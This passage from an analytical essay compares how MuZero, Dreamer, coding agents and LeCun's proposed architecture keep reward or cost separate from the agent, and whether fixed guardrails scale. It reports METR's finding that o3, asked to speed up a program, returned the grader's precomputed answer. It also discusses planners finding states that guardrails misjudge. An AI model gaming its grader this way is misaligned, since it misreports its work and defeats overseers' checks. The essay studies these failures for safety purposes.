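Language-model agents, which write code and operate software for users, keep reward external in a simpler way. In one common form of training, the agent writes a program, a separate process runs tests on it, and the agent receives a reward if the tests pass. The agent usually has no separate world model or reward predictor to plan with. On the four tests, it resembles the agent that learns a policy directly from real rewards. It passes the source test when the grader is a fixed program and fails when the grader is another trained model, as it often is for essays or advice.

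Even a fixed grader is safe only if the agent can't reach it. AlphaTensor could only submit a list of moves to be checked, but a coding agent may work on the same computer as its tests. In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a faster program, instead found the correct answer the grader had already computed and returned it.

MuZero would have to stumble on such a trick before its reward predictor could learn to value it, but a language model has read about tests and graders and can work out the trick in advance. One case doesn't show whether o3 was pursuing the score itself or repeating a habit that had earned reward in training, but it is evidence against the idea that moving the grader outside the network is enough. LeCun's design has no separate grader that sends a signal to the agent, so the agent couldn't use this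 particular trick. It could still look for states that its intrinsic cost scores incorrectly.

### From small agents to large ones

The best reason to extend the record to larger agents is that they would face the same shortage of readable states. LeCun's own examples of intrinsic costs differ greatly in what they require:

| Cost term | What could supply its input |
|---|---|
| Excessive force on the robot's body | Force sensors |
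| Low energy reserves | A battery meter |
| Failure to stand up | Orientation and joint sensors |
| Closeness to fire | A thermometer nearby, a trained recognizer at a distance |
| Praise from people | A trained recognizer |
| Joy or pain in nearby people | A trained recognizer |

The terms that protect the robot are mostly easy to measure, but those that would make it care about people are usually hard to measure, with exceptions such as keeping a set distance from anyone a laser scanner detects. Engineers had a similar problem with the half-cheetah, whose reward is easier to compute from joint angles than from a camera image. More computing power doesn't make it possible to read joy directly from a sensor.

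There is also good reason to doubt the comparison. MuZero and Dreamer were designed to get high scores, with no safety reason to keep reward separate. Training a reward predictor was a choice of convenience, so it is poor evidence about what is possible. This objection is strongest on the weights test, where stopping the reward gradient did little harm to DreamerV2's performance on most measures. It is weaker on the source test, because the goal-image planners were deliberately designed to avoid learned rewards and still ended up with a trained encoder inside their cost function.

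Large world models also increasingly begin training without rewards, as Dreamer 4 and the V-JEPA 2 encoder did. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that learns to generate what comes next from text, images, video and 3D data. The company hopes it will help robots plan. If this trend continues, large agents may pass the weights test during pretraining because the most readily available data contains no rewards. The decision test doesn't become easier in the same way. Dreamer 4's designers, for example, still trained a reward predictor when they wanted the agent to act.

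Scale has opposing effects on how well guardrails work. A larger model should represent people and objects more accurately, which would help a decoder give a written guardrail correct inputs. But a stronger planner also searches more widely and is more likely to find states where the decoder is wrong. Results from the small agents don't show which effect would be larger, because none of these agents combined a pretrained world model of this size with a powerful search and a fixed set of guardrails.

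AMI Labs' early applications may not settle the question either. Observer lists industrial process control first among the company's intended uses, followed by automation, wearable devices, robotics and health care. In a chemical plant, the important states are temperatures, pressures and flows, so a fixed cost function could work there much as it does in PILCO and PETS. Success in a plant would be real evidence for LeCun's planner, but only weak evidence for guardrails that have to recognize distress. A more direct test would be to let a robot's world model keep learning for months while a fixed guardrail reads the model's states, and count the violations that the guardrail misses but an independent instrument records.
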